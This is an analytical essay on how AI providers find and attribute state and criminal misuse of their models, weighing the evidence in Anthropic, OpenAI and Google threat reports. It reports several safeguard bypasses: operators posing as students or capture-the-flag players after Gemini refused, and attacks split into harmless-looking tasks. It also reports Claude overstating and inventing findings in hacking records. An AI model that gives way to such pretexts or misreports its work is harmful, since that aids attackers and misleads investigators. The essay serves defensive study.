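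Hackers can also leave a false trail without planning to frame anyone. They steal API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model, and use them for their own work. The activity then appears at first to belong to the company that lost the key, so an investigator who trusted the account details would start with the victim. One French-speaking hacktivist rotated between stolen keys to blend in with the legitimate owners' traffic.

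The best protection against impostors is evidence that a forger could not arrange. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched text Claude had generated. An impostor could not easily get Sputnik to publish new text but could copy an existing post into a chatbot, so the match is much stronger evidence if Claude generated the text first. Investigators can check this by comparing timestamps. The Iranian content on IRGC-aligned channels is weaker evidence of the same kind, because sympathetic channels may republish useful material without knowing who wrote it.

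Evidence from outside the provider also helps. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an INPACT project that investigates the mercenary group. The project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. A forger would have had to fool both the researchers and Anthropic, using different evidence for each.

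Investigators can also consider the amount of work. Someone laying a false trail needs to produce only enough to be caught, so months of tedious drafts, corrections and follow-up questions are more likely to come from a real office working through its quarterly plan. This check is less reliable against an intelligence service, which can pay someone to produce that much material.

### What a wrong attribution would cost

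Anthropic did not print the names of the Iranian officials, but readers may be able to work out who the "director-level official" at a named observatory is. If the identification were wrong, that person could be sanctioned for someone else's work. Being seen as a commander of cognitive warfare could also be physically dangerous in a year when Iran was at war with the United States and Israel.

The same report's handling of a Chinese hacking case is more troubling. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates and withheld their names, but it published their likely city, their field of study, one student's past internship and the company where that student was interviewing. Classmates could probably identify them. Anthropic was more careful with the scientists in its biology cases, withholding even their countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. The students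 may have done far worse than the scientists, but that is a reason to be sure they did it, since a mistake could end an innocent student's career before it starts.

An accusation between states becomes part of any dispute they already have. The Emirati operation included files on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, where a civil war has continued since 2023. Sudan's government accuses the Emirates of fuelling that war. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called such accusations "baseless" and cited the International Court of Justice's dismissal of Sudan's case, but the court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts. The ministry's *Statement by the UAE Assistant Minister for Security and Military Affairs* (2025) also rejected a non-governmental organization's report about howitzers in Sudan, saying the claims lacked "substantiated evidence".

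Any provider that names the Emirates should expect the same reply. A correct attribution would give Sudan evidence of an attempt to manipulate the UN, but a wrong one would give the Emirates an example to use against every later accusation, including accurate ones.

News coverage can make an accusation sound more certain than the investigators were. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) kept the phrase "with high confidence", and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) referred to "allegedly malicious uses". But the headline of Estado de Minas' *Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026) translates as "Emirates used AI against UN experts on Sudan, says Anthropic". The summary of Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda,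 Spy On Dissidents* describes the accounts' activity as "attempts by Iran".

Like journalists, Anthropic drops some hedges when it summarizes its findings. In its case study of the Chinese dossiers, it says that one operator ran what was "likely" a religious affairs intelligence desk, but in the introduction to the same chapter it says flatly that a Chinese intelligence unit has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated the flat version. Anthropic also lists ghost-written testimony "delivered" at the UN Human Rights Council among its general trends, but in the Emirati case study it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The summary needs the same hedges as the case study because many readers will see only the summary.

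### What a provider should be able to show before it names someone

Naming an institution in public should require more proof than banning an account. A provider can ban a user for breaking its rules without knowing who they are, as Anthropic did in the anti-torpedo case. It can also share indicators without naming a sponsor, so the need to warn defenders quickly is a poor reason to publish an attribution early.

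The standard of evidence should rise as the name becomes more specific. Language and targets combined with telemetry may be enough to name a country, if the provider states its doubts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) did this for the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts, which it said "likely originated in China". Naming an institution should require at least one piece of evidence that connects it to the account and that an impostor could not easily have produced. The Bina attribution passes this test if the telemetry is as good as Anthropic implies. The ICCO attribution is quite plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it passes. Publishing a private individual's name is rarely worth the risk, since defenders can usually act on the accounts and the methods without it.

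A provider should also state its confidence in each judgement and explain any change in it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a hacking operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "high confidence" in this. In September 2026, Anthropic called the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's confidence fell or somebody just chose a more cautious word.

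That earlier report also drew criticism from independent researchers, who disputed its claim of an unprecedented automated attack, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticized the company's motives. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence that others can check, though it does not make an attribution false.

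Providers should therefore declare their interests. The Intercept (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had invested in Anthropic, though probably with a small stake and limited influence. If anything, this would have given Anthropic a reason to keep quiet about the Emirates, so publishing the case counts in its favour. But its account of the case should have mentioned the stake. In contrast, Anthropic has a reason to publicise its accusations that Chinese AI companies copied Claude, because those companies are its competitors.

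The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", as a user on X quoted by The National (2026) complained. Outsiders can search for the project codes, codenames and distribution channels that Anthropic published in the Iranian case, but they cannot see the prompts or the telemetry. Publishing those would expose private conversations and show operators which habits gave them away. A provider could instead let a few outside researchers examine the evidence in confidence before it names an institution, and then report whether they agreed.

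## The hacking group that pasted its server address and key into Gemini

The Iranian propaganda offices told Claude who they were. An Iranian hacking group that used Google's Gemini in 2025 lied about who it was, but it pasted in its server address and key, which investigators could act on straight away.

Google calls the group TEMP.Zagros, and many other researchers call it MuddyWater. The Iranian state sponsors it, and it often sends phishing emails from corporate accounts it has taken over. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the group had started writing its own malware instead of relying on public tools, and that it used Gemini to research how. When Gemini's safeguards blocked them, the operators claimed to be students working on a final university project or said they were "writing a paper".

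The group also asked Gemini for help with a script that received encrypted requests, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside. The code contained the domain of the group's control server and the script's encryption key. Although the group's statements to Gemini were false, its code incidentally revealed true details, presumably because the script needed a real address to work.

### Why the address and the key mattered

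A control server is the computer hackers use to send instructions to the machines they have broken into. Its domain is its name on the internet. Infected machines have to contact the server, so anyone who knows the domain can search network records for machines that have done so, which probably belong to victims. Companies can also block the domain, and the firm that hosts the server can shut it down. Banning the group's Gemini account would have ended its access to the assistant without identifying any victims or cutting the infected machines off from the server.

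An encryption key is a secret value used to scramble messages and, in many systems, to unscramble them. Depending on how the group set up its encryption, a defender who had recorded traffic between the server and a victim might be able to decrypt it with the key and see what the hackers took. The key could also link separate attacks, since two programs that contain the same key probably have the same authors.

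Google reports that the find helped its "broader disruption of the attacker's campaign", but it doesn't list the steps it took. It was unusually well placed to act. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, so Google's investigators can look for a domain in places unrelated to AI. A company that only runs an assistant would have to share the domain with someone else to get the same benefit.

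### Do coding agents reveal more?

MuddyWater's operators chose to paste that script and apparently overlooked the server address and key in it. Operators who use a coding agent often don't choose what to send, because the agent opens whichever files the task seems to require.

One of the hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report made much the same mistake as MuddyWater. The hacker, a French speaker known as "frkoo", was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it. frkoo downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. frkoo also exposed their own server's address, several Telegram bot tokens, and a proxy's login details by leaving them in code.

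A bot token is effectively the password to an automated Telegram account. When the cybersecurity company Group-IB monitored a Telegram bot that MuddyWater was using as a control channel in early 2026, it could see which commands the operators ran on victims' machines and which tools they installed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did anything with frkoo's tokens or explain how each item was discovered. At least one of frkoo's slips, an upload to a public text-sharing site, was visible to other people.

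GTG-10007, the Chinese group that included two undergraduates, disclosed more valuable material. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations, and its agents saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion, and standing instructions between sessions. Unlike a server address, a target list can include organizations that the hackers have not broken into yet. The stolen credentials show which passwords the victims need to change.

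But the records an agent writes can be wrong. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude kept detailed files on the credentials, data and systems it had obtained, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by listing credentials that did not work. An investigator who trusted those files without checking them might warn a company about a breach that never happened.

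Agents can also make an operation harder to recognise. In the same campaign, the operators' own software split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. An Iranian operator who was building spying tools spread the work over free Claude accounts in 16 separate organizations and presented much of it as ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into pieces. The provider still receives all the pieces, but someone has to realise that they belong together, and that is harder when there are many of them. The espionage campaign involved thousands of requests, at times several per second, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data.

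Coding agents probably increase how much operators reveal, though nobody seems to have measured it. The published cases are a biased sample, since a provider is more likely to catch and describe the operators who gave a lot away. Operators can also stop some of the leaks easily, because keeping passwords and keys out of code is a basic programming habit, but it is much harder to hide the targets from an agent they are using to attack them.

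### What a provider can do with such a find

The simplest response is to ban the account. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes bans on accounts that were only "potentially associated" with North Korean hackers. But some operators now plan for bans. Google found one China-linked group trying to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them, so losing an account would disrupt the group very little.

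A provider can also retrain its classifiers and the model. Another China-linked hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already compromised, and Gemini declined. When the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking competition, Gemini helped. The hacker then began many prompts with the same excuse. Google used the case to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini, which should hinder others who try the same trick. The drawback is that real competitors use the same words, and Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that their questions would be benign.

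Warning victims is probably the most valuable use of a find like MuddyWater's domain. A company that knows about a break-in can shut the hackers out, whichever AI model they use next. Anthropic notified affected organizations during the November 2025 espionage case, in which hackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. It also worked with victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. A provider that learns of a previously unknown flaw in a product can also warn the manufacturer. GTG-10007's agents produced more than a dozen possible flaws of this kind in a single month, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it told the manufacturers.

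The provider can share what it knows with other companies, as OpenAI did when it noticed a banned Kenyan operator back on its platform and alerted Anthropic. Anthropic then found one person using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them sound like spontaneous public comment. Many of the tweets praised Kenya's energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic, which tracks the case as GTG-54004, removed the account and built a way to detect similar behaviour.

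The tip prevented little direct harm, since Anthropic found that the tweets had not reached any real audience. But sharing information matters even for a small operation, because otherwise someone banned by one AI company can carry on at the next, where investigators have to discover the operation again. Companies can also share more in private than they would publish. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the network of deceptive dating apps got past their app store reviews, but left those details out of its public list of indicators.

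Informing the authorities makes sense when the response requires powers a company lacks. One Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, including a list of personnel taken from captions on public military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and shared intelligence with government authorities. Reporting an individual user to the police raises harder questions, and the law limits what a provider may hand over to anyone.

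Finally, a provider can publish its findings. Malpedia, a public library of malware research, now indexes Anthropic's reports by group number, so a researcher who comes across GTG-10007 can quickly find the report on it. Published indicators can also help providers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already written about. The email address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly sent phishing messages.

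A provider should normally warn victims and share indicators privately before it publishes them, because the hackers read the reports too. Once a domain appears in public, they will abandon it, and they may delete evidence on victims' machines.

### Which disclosures last

MuddyWater's later activity shows how quickly a server address can lose its value. Group-IB found that three of MuddyWater's control domains from January and February 2026 were each in use for about 4 to 12 days. Registering a new domain is cheap and quick. Takedowns have limits too, because Group-IB found MuddyWater's servers spread across several commercial hosts, including "bulletproof" ones, which tend to ignore complaints.

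Some malware makes the switch even easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an Android program whose operators can replace its control server and the keys it uses to access Gemini while it runs on a victim's phone. File signatures become outdated just as quickly when AI agents keep rebuilding the malware, as the Russian hotel Wi-Fi hackers' agents did.

An old domain is still useful because a company can search its past records for it to look for signs of a break-in. Investigators can also use it to connect an old campaign to a new one. One of MuddyWater's 2026 servers displayed the same web page as a server from October 2025, which helped Group-IB link the two.

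Methods usually last longer, because hackers can replace a server in minutes but have to retrain to work differently. In early 2026, MuddyWater was still starting attacks with phishing emails and malicious Office documents, and left some of the same tools on its servers as before. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of such habits that includes an entry for MuddyWater. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) applied the catalogue to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. Defenders can still use this kind of information after every domain connected with those accounts has stopped working.

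But methods are less useful than domains for identifying who is responsible. Only one group is likely to control a particular server, whereas several of the hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used the same public attack software or something derived from it. Anthropic also warns that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign of a skilled attacker.

A hacking group can keep the same aims while changing its tools and servers. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described four waves of attacks by the same Iranian group on one marine and energy company between August 2025 and February 2026. Learning that it was a long-term target would have helped the company more than blocking any one domain.

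The people in a hacking group change more slowly than anything else about it. A hacker can drop an alias like "frkoo" but can't easily change their native language or colleagues. Group-IB found that someone setting up a MuddyWater server had typed a common command with the keyboard set to Persian, and the resulting gibberish supported the link to Iran.

### Ban at once or keep watching?

This difference in shelf life is one reason to watch an account before banning it. A provider can share a server address the day it finds it, but may need weeks to learn what a group wants and who belongs to it. The police-linked ChatGPT user asked for help planning the Takaichi campaign, and two weeks later gave OpenAI the hashtag that exposed it.

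Banning too early can also leave most of an operation intact. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A biology platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days. Other operators leave for models the provider can't monitor. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some had switched to open-source models after the company's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction.

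Watching also gives investigators time to make sure they have the right person. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or modifying code. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or 3%. Those figures cover every kind of ban, so they are weak evidence of how often its investigators wrongly accuse someone of hacking.

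But a provider that waits keeps serving an attacker who is harming other people. Hacking can move much faster than an investigation. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker in the same collective used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack more organizations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic doesn't say when it noticed, but if it had known and waited, it would have shared responsibility for the later attacks.

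The objection is much stronger when the operator uses an agent. OpenAI's model was correcting the prose of the police-linked user's reports, while in the November 2025 espionage campaign Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A provider that watches such an operation is running most of the attack on its own computers. Providers therefore often have the least excuse for leaving open the accounts that would reveal the most.

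In that case, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and authorities. Each ban could have alerted the hackers to the investigation, but waiting to ban all the accounts together would have given them up to ten more days of help.

Another compromise is to leave an account open but block the harmful requests, so the provider still sees what the operator asks for. MuddyWater's operators kept trying new excuses after Gemini's refusals, and Anthropic learned enough from blocked requests about the chikungunya virus to open a full investigation. The approach only works if the safeguards recognise the harmful requests, which is difficult when an operator splits an attack into harmless-looking tasks.

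No provider seems to have published a clear policy on this choice. Anthropic says in its transparency hub that it "may" warn, suspend or terminate users who break its rules, which leaves the timing open. In its September 2026 report, it says that it bans the accounts in an influence operation once it has identified the operation. It comes closest to a policy of waiting with the proxy accounts that Chinese AI companies use to copy Claude. It tries to trace these accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them together, instead of banning them individually. But the harm from waiting in those cases falls largely on Anthropic, so the policy is a poor guide to cases where hackers are emptying someone else's database.

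A reasonable rule would be to stop the model from helping as soon as investigators have good evidence that an account is attacking someone, and to warn the victims without waiting for the full details. Continuing to watch the account is easier to defend when the model is doing clerical work or refusing to help, but even then someone outside the investigation team should approve it and it should have a deadline. Providers should also publish when they first noticed an operation and when they banned it. Google gives neither date for MuddyWater, so outsiders can't tell how long the group kept its access after pasting in the script.

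## How much of Anthropic's September 2026 report rests on what operators disclosed

The police-linked ChatGPT user, the Iranian propaganda offices and MuddyWater all disclosed a lot, which is largely why their cases are worth describing. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how much providers generally depend on disclosure. Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a broader check because it covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking to biology.

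By this reference's count, the report contains 44 cases. In 23 of them, Anthropic clearly credits the operator's own words or files with revealing who the operator was, what they planned or how they worked. Anthropic does not say in any of them that it first found the operator through a disclosure.

### How the count works

Every group with its own GTG number counts as one case, and so does each of the five biology case studies, which have no numbers. There are three questions about each case:

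- **How did Anthropic first find the activity?** Only an explicit statement counts.
- **Does Anthropic credit the operator's words or files with revealing their identity, affiliation, plan or workflow?** Files that the operator had Claude write count too. An ordinary instruction, such as a request for a fake news article, does not, since otherwise every case would qualify.
- **Does Anthropic cite evidence from outside Claude?** The evidence has to support the attribution or show that the activity reached the outside world. General background about a government does not count.

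A case is doubtful if Anthropic states a fact that probably came from such a source but doesn't identify the source. Another reader could reasonably classify several cases differently. The cases also differ greatly in size. One is a single account that wrote Kenyan tweets, and another is Alibaba's campaign of more than 151 million exchanges.

### How Anthropic found the operations

In 30 of the 44 cases, Anthropic doesn't say how it found the activity. In nine it refers only to its own investigations, and in two only to its own detections. It is more specific about the other three. All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off about the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, OpenAI tipped it off about the Kenyan operator, and a classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application.

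Eight of the 30 cases are doubtful because Anthropic says, in general terms, that it uses metadata and irregular activity to find the proxy accounts behind the seven cases of Chinese AI companies copying Claude, and says something similar about the deceptive dating apps. If telemetry exposed all eight, 22 cases would remain unexplained. Anthropic's threat intelligence page lists its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways of finding misuse, but does not give the share found by each.

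Disclosure may have played a larger part than this suggests, because a frank operator is presumably more likely to set off a classifier. Anthropic says that planning a propaganda campaign and choosing its targets "produce signals that our systems are trained to detect". The chikungunya application named a military institute, which also helped prompt a full investigation.

Still, the Central African case shows how an operator's disclosures can help explain an operation that others have already found. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that the Wagner Group created and funded a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator's use of Claude showed how they ran the station's propaganda. They had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", score articles by staff, and recommend whom to fire. They also forged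 Ministry of Defence documents. A listener could have suspected the station's loyalties from its broadcasts, but could not have known from them that the station graded its journalists on loyalty.

### What the operators' words and files contributed

The table gives the results by chapter. The column on identity is a subset of the clear cases.

| Chapter | Cases | Operator's words or files clearly credited | Doubtful | Credited for identity or affiliation | Outside evidence clearly cited | Doubtful |
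|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Scams | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copying of Claude by AI companies | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **44** | **23** | **17** | **15** | **11** | **5** |

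Disclosure therefore contributed to between 52% and 91% of the cases, depending on how many of the doubtful ones count. The range is wide because Anthropic often states a fact about an operator without explaining how it knows.

The weapons cases show how much a provider can learn from what operators disclose. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 km. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, its members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong, and Anthropic concluded that the test had apparently failed. Governments and UN panels have traditionally had to learn about such programs from recovered hardware and public sources.

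Operators' statements can also reveal a purpose that their actions leave unclear. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and stole keys to AI services. That would look like ordinary theft, but the group said its goal was to access a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released; all its attempts to do so failed.

Other investigations did not need disclosures from the operators. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to the French advertising agency through the sites' shared hosting, and does not credit anything the operators said about themselves. This is one of four cases with neither a clear nor a doubtful sign of disclosure. The others are a fake reseller of Claude access that stole its customers' passwords, the Iranian who built spying tools from 16 separate organizations, and the Chinese AI company MiniMax.

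These are the 17 doubtful cases:

| Case | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|
| The Russian hotel Wi-Fi hackers, the Chinese group with two undergraduates, and the French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic mentions planning, saved target lists or tracked targets, but doesn't say that it drew its findings from the operators' files |
| The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | They made claims about their attacks and exposed server details, possibly somewhere other than Claude |
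| Russian state media staff | Anthropic identifies one as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova without giving a source |
| The Kenyan operator | Anthropic concludes that they had settled their messages in advance, apparently because they supplied draft posts |
| A commercial surveillance vendor, the Malian consultant, and the Iranian who compiled naval targeting handbooks | Anthropic names a company or a government client without saying how it knows |
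| The contractor monitoring public opinion for Chinese officials | The operating manual and briefings probably informed the attribution, but Anthropic doesn't say so |
| An Iranian who profiled people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | The operator supplied a list of targets, but Anthropic doesn't discuss what it revealed |
| Six Chinese AI companies | Anthropic describes their internal training methods in detail without giving a source |

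### Where outside evidence is missing

Anthropic cites outside evidence for all nine influence operations but for only two of the other 35 cases. Propaganda has to appear in public to work, so investigators can look for it, but a weapons designer has no reason to publish a specification, and a surveillance office keeps its dossiers private.

The cases that rely most on operators' own accounts are the hardest to check. In 15 cases, Anthropic says the operator's words or files helped show who they were or whom they worked for. It cites outside evidence in three of these, and that evidence doesn't always bear on identity. In the Emirati case, for example, coordinated posts on X show that the campaign existed but not that officials ordered it. For the other 12, which include nine weapons and biology cases, readers have only Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have confirmation that it can't publish,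 perhaps from a government, but readers can't assume that it does.

Only one of the surveillance cases has outside support. In that case, an account was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure found in leaked Colombian military files, and the capabilities in the brochure closely matched what the account was building. This support is useful because neither the journalists nor the brochure depended on anything the user told Claude.

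### How far to trust operators' own figures

A provider's report can include both numbers the provider counted and numbers an operator disclosed. Anthropic can count the messages the dating apps sent through Claude, but it can't count the people an operator deceived elsewhere, so it may have only the operator's figure for that.

OpenAI acknowledged in its February 2026 report that its accounts of both scam cases relied heavily on "the scammers' own inputs", which it could not verify. In the romance scam, the inputs suggested that the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. In the second scam, a network posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and its inputs suggested that victims lost thousands of dollars each.

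The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the second scam. These warnings are good evidence that the scam was real, but they don't confirm the amounts. The "kill" values in the romance scammers' reports are even weaker evidence, because they are forecasts of what a victim might pay.

Software can produce unreliable figures too. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with more than 1,000 fake X accounts. Its dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. The company was also selling the platform, so it had a reason to display large numbers.

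An Iranian surveillance organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. That exact figure may come from a database, but officials who have to meet a quota can inflate exact numbers as easily as round ones. It is safest to treat such figures as the operator's claims and leave them out of any total of proven harm.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve the problem of relying on a few dozen chosen cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts, but the study doesn't report how many each identified.

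The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to MITRE's catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the ratings were added instead of multiplied, an account could score highly even if one element was missing, so an inexperienced user who accidentally made a dangerous program would still register as a concern.

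The study shows what attackers asked Claude to do. About 67% of the accounts were used to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, were used for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network). But the published results don't include how many users named an employer, revealed a plan or exposed a server, so they can't show how common disclosure is. They also can't show how many hackers there were, since one person may hold many accounts, and the pro-Awami League operator in Bangladesh had 29.

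The bigger problem is that the sample favors hackers who revealed more. Guru and colleagues chose a subset of the banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the activity. A hacker who revealed little was less likely to be banned and, if banned, less likely to be included. This may help explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Hackers may prefer it, but using a coding agent also tends to reveal more about what they are doing.

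The same caution applies to the study's finding that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, though they also saw more accounts asking for help with live operations.

The study does show how unusual the cases in the September 2026 report are. AI executed or orchestrated the attack in most of the report's hacking operations, whereas most of the 832 accounts in the study used Claude mainly to prepare. The two periods overlap by only a few months, so hackers' habits may have changed. But Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

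### Why known cases overstate disclosure

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 operators use an assistant and 300 of them plainly disclose what they are doing. The provider catches half of those 300 and 5% of the other 700, so it knows of 150 operators who disclosed and 35 who didn't. Operators disclosed what they were doing in 81% of the 185 known cases, even though only 30% of all operators did.

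Now suppose that 200 of the people who disclose learn to keep quiet, and nothing else changes:

| | 300 operators disclose | 100 operators disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Caught after disclosing | 150 | 50 |
| Caught without disclosing | 35 | 45 |
| Total known cases | 185 | 95 |
| Share of known cases with disclosure | 81% | 53% |
| Operators not caught | 815 | 905 |

The number of known cases falls by almost half, even though there are just as many operators. A provider that judged its progress by case count might conclude that misuse was declining when it had only become harder to see.

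The distortion comes from the difference between the two catch rates. If the provider caught 20% of both groups, 30% of the 200 operators it knew of would have disclosed, the same share as in the whole population. Nobody outside the providers knows the real rates, and the providers probably don't either, because they can't count the operators they miss. The finding that disclosure contributed to at least 23 of Anthropic's 44 cases is therefore very weak evidence of what share of all operators disclose.

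Cases that begin with an outside tip partly avoid this problem. All Eyes on Wagner found the Central African operation without relying on anything the operator told Claude, so the operator's openness can't explain the discovery. With a hundred such cases, a provider could better estimate how often operators disclose something useful. The estimate would still have some bias, because tips favour operators who leave public traces. Anthropic's report contains only two such cases.

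### What providers gain from the cases they publish

Providers add further selection when they choose which cases to publish. An operator who names their ministry makes a far better case study than one banned because of payment records and suspicious login patterns. Providers may also prefer cases that support their commercial or political positions.

In seven of its 44 cases, Anthropic accuses Chinese AI companies, its competitors, of copying Claude. It attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but it doesn't clearly say in any of the seven that its knowledge came from the accused company's own words or files, and it cites no clear outside confirmation. Anthropic may be protecting its detection methods, which is legitimate, but it explains its evidence least in these cases, where it also has the most to gain from being believed.

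Anthropic's general accusation has some outside support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory in the same week, accusing Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent.

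Anthropic also reports no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of copying. Their stricter safeguards may well be the reason. But the company would report the same thing if it had failed to notice misuse, and it has a commercial interest in crediting the safeguards.

OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest when it exposed the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts, since it needs data centers to run its models. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* observed that a sceptic would expect the company to portray opposition to data centers as Chinese influence. It cited a finding that 71% of Americans opposed having a data center built near their home, up from 42% nine months earlier, and Bloomberg's finding that electricity prices had risen near data centers.

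Researchers elsewhere have found little sign of a larger campaign. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that evidence beyond OpenAI's limited findings "remains thin", and Darren Linvill, a researcher it interviewed, said, "We haven't found much." The story also describes a report by the pro-cryptocurrency Bitcoin Policy Institute that blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists but offered little direct evidence.

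OpenAI called the debate legitimate and said the accounts had exploited existing concerns with no evident effect on public opinion. It also cited a precedent that did not depend on its own data. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had found fake Chinese accounts attacking Western rare earth companies. The small operation OpenAI described was probably real, but it is very weak evidence about why Americans oppose data centers.

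### What outside researchers found missing

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign because it contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," wrote Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in a comment quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

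Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had to intervene or which tasks AI had sped up. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the attacks and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution, though it added that this didn't make the attribution wrong.

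Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. He also gave some of the reasons for blaming China, though he said he could not reveal everything. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and their targets fit the interests of the Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

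None of the reasons he gave depends on what the hackers said about themselves. If those reasons are representative of the full evidence, Anthropic's most famous attribution is based on behaviour, infrastructure and telemetry, which counts against the idea that providers mainly catch people who confess.

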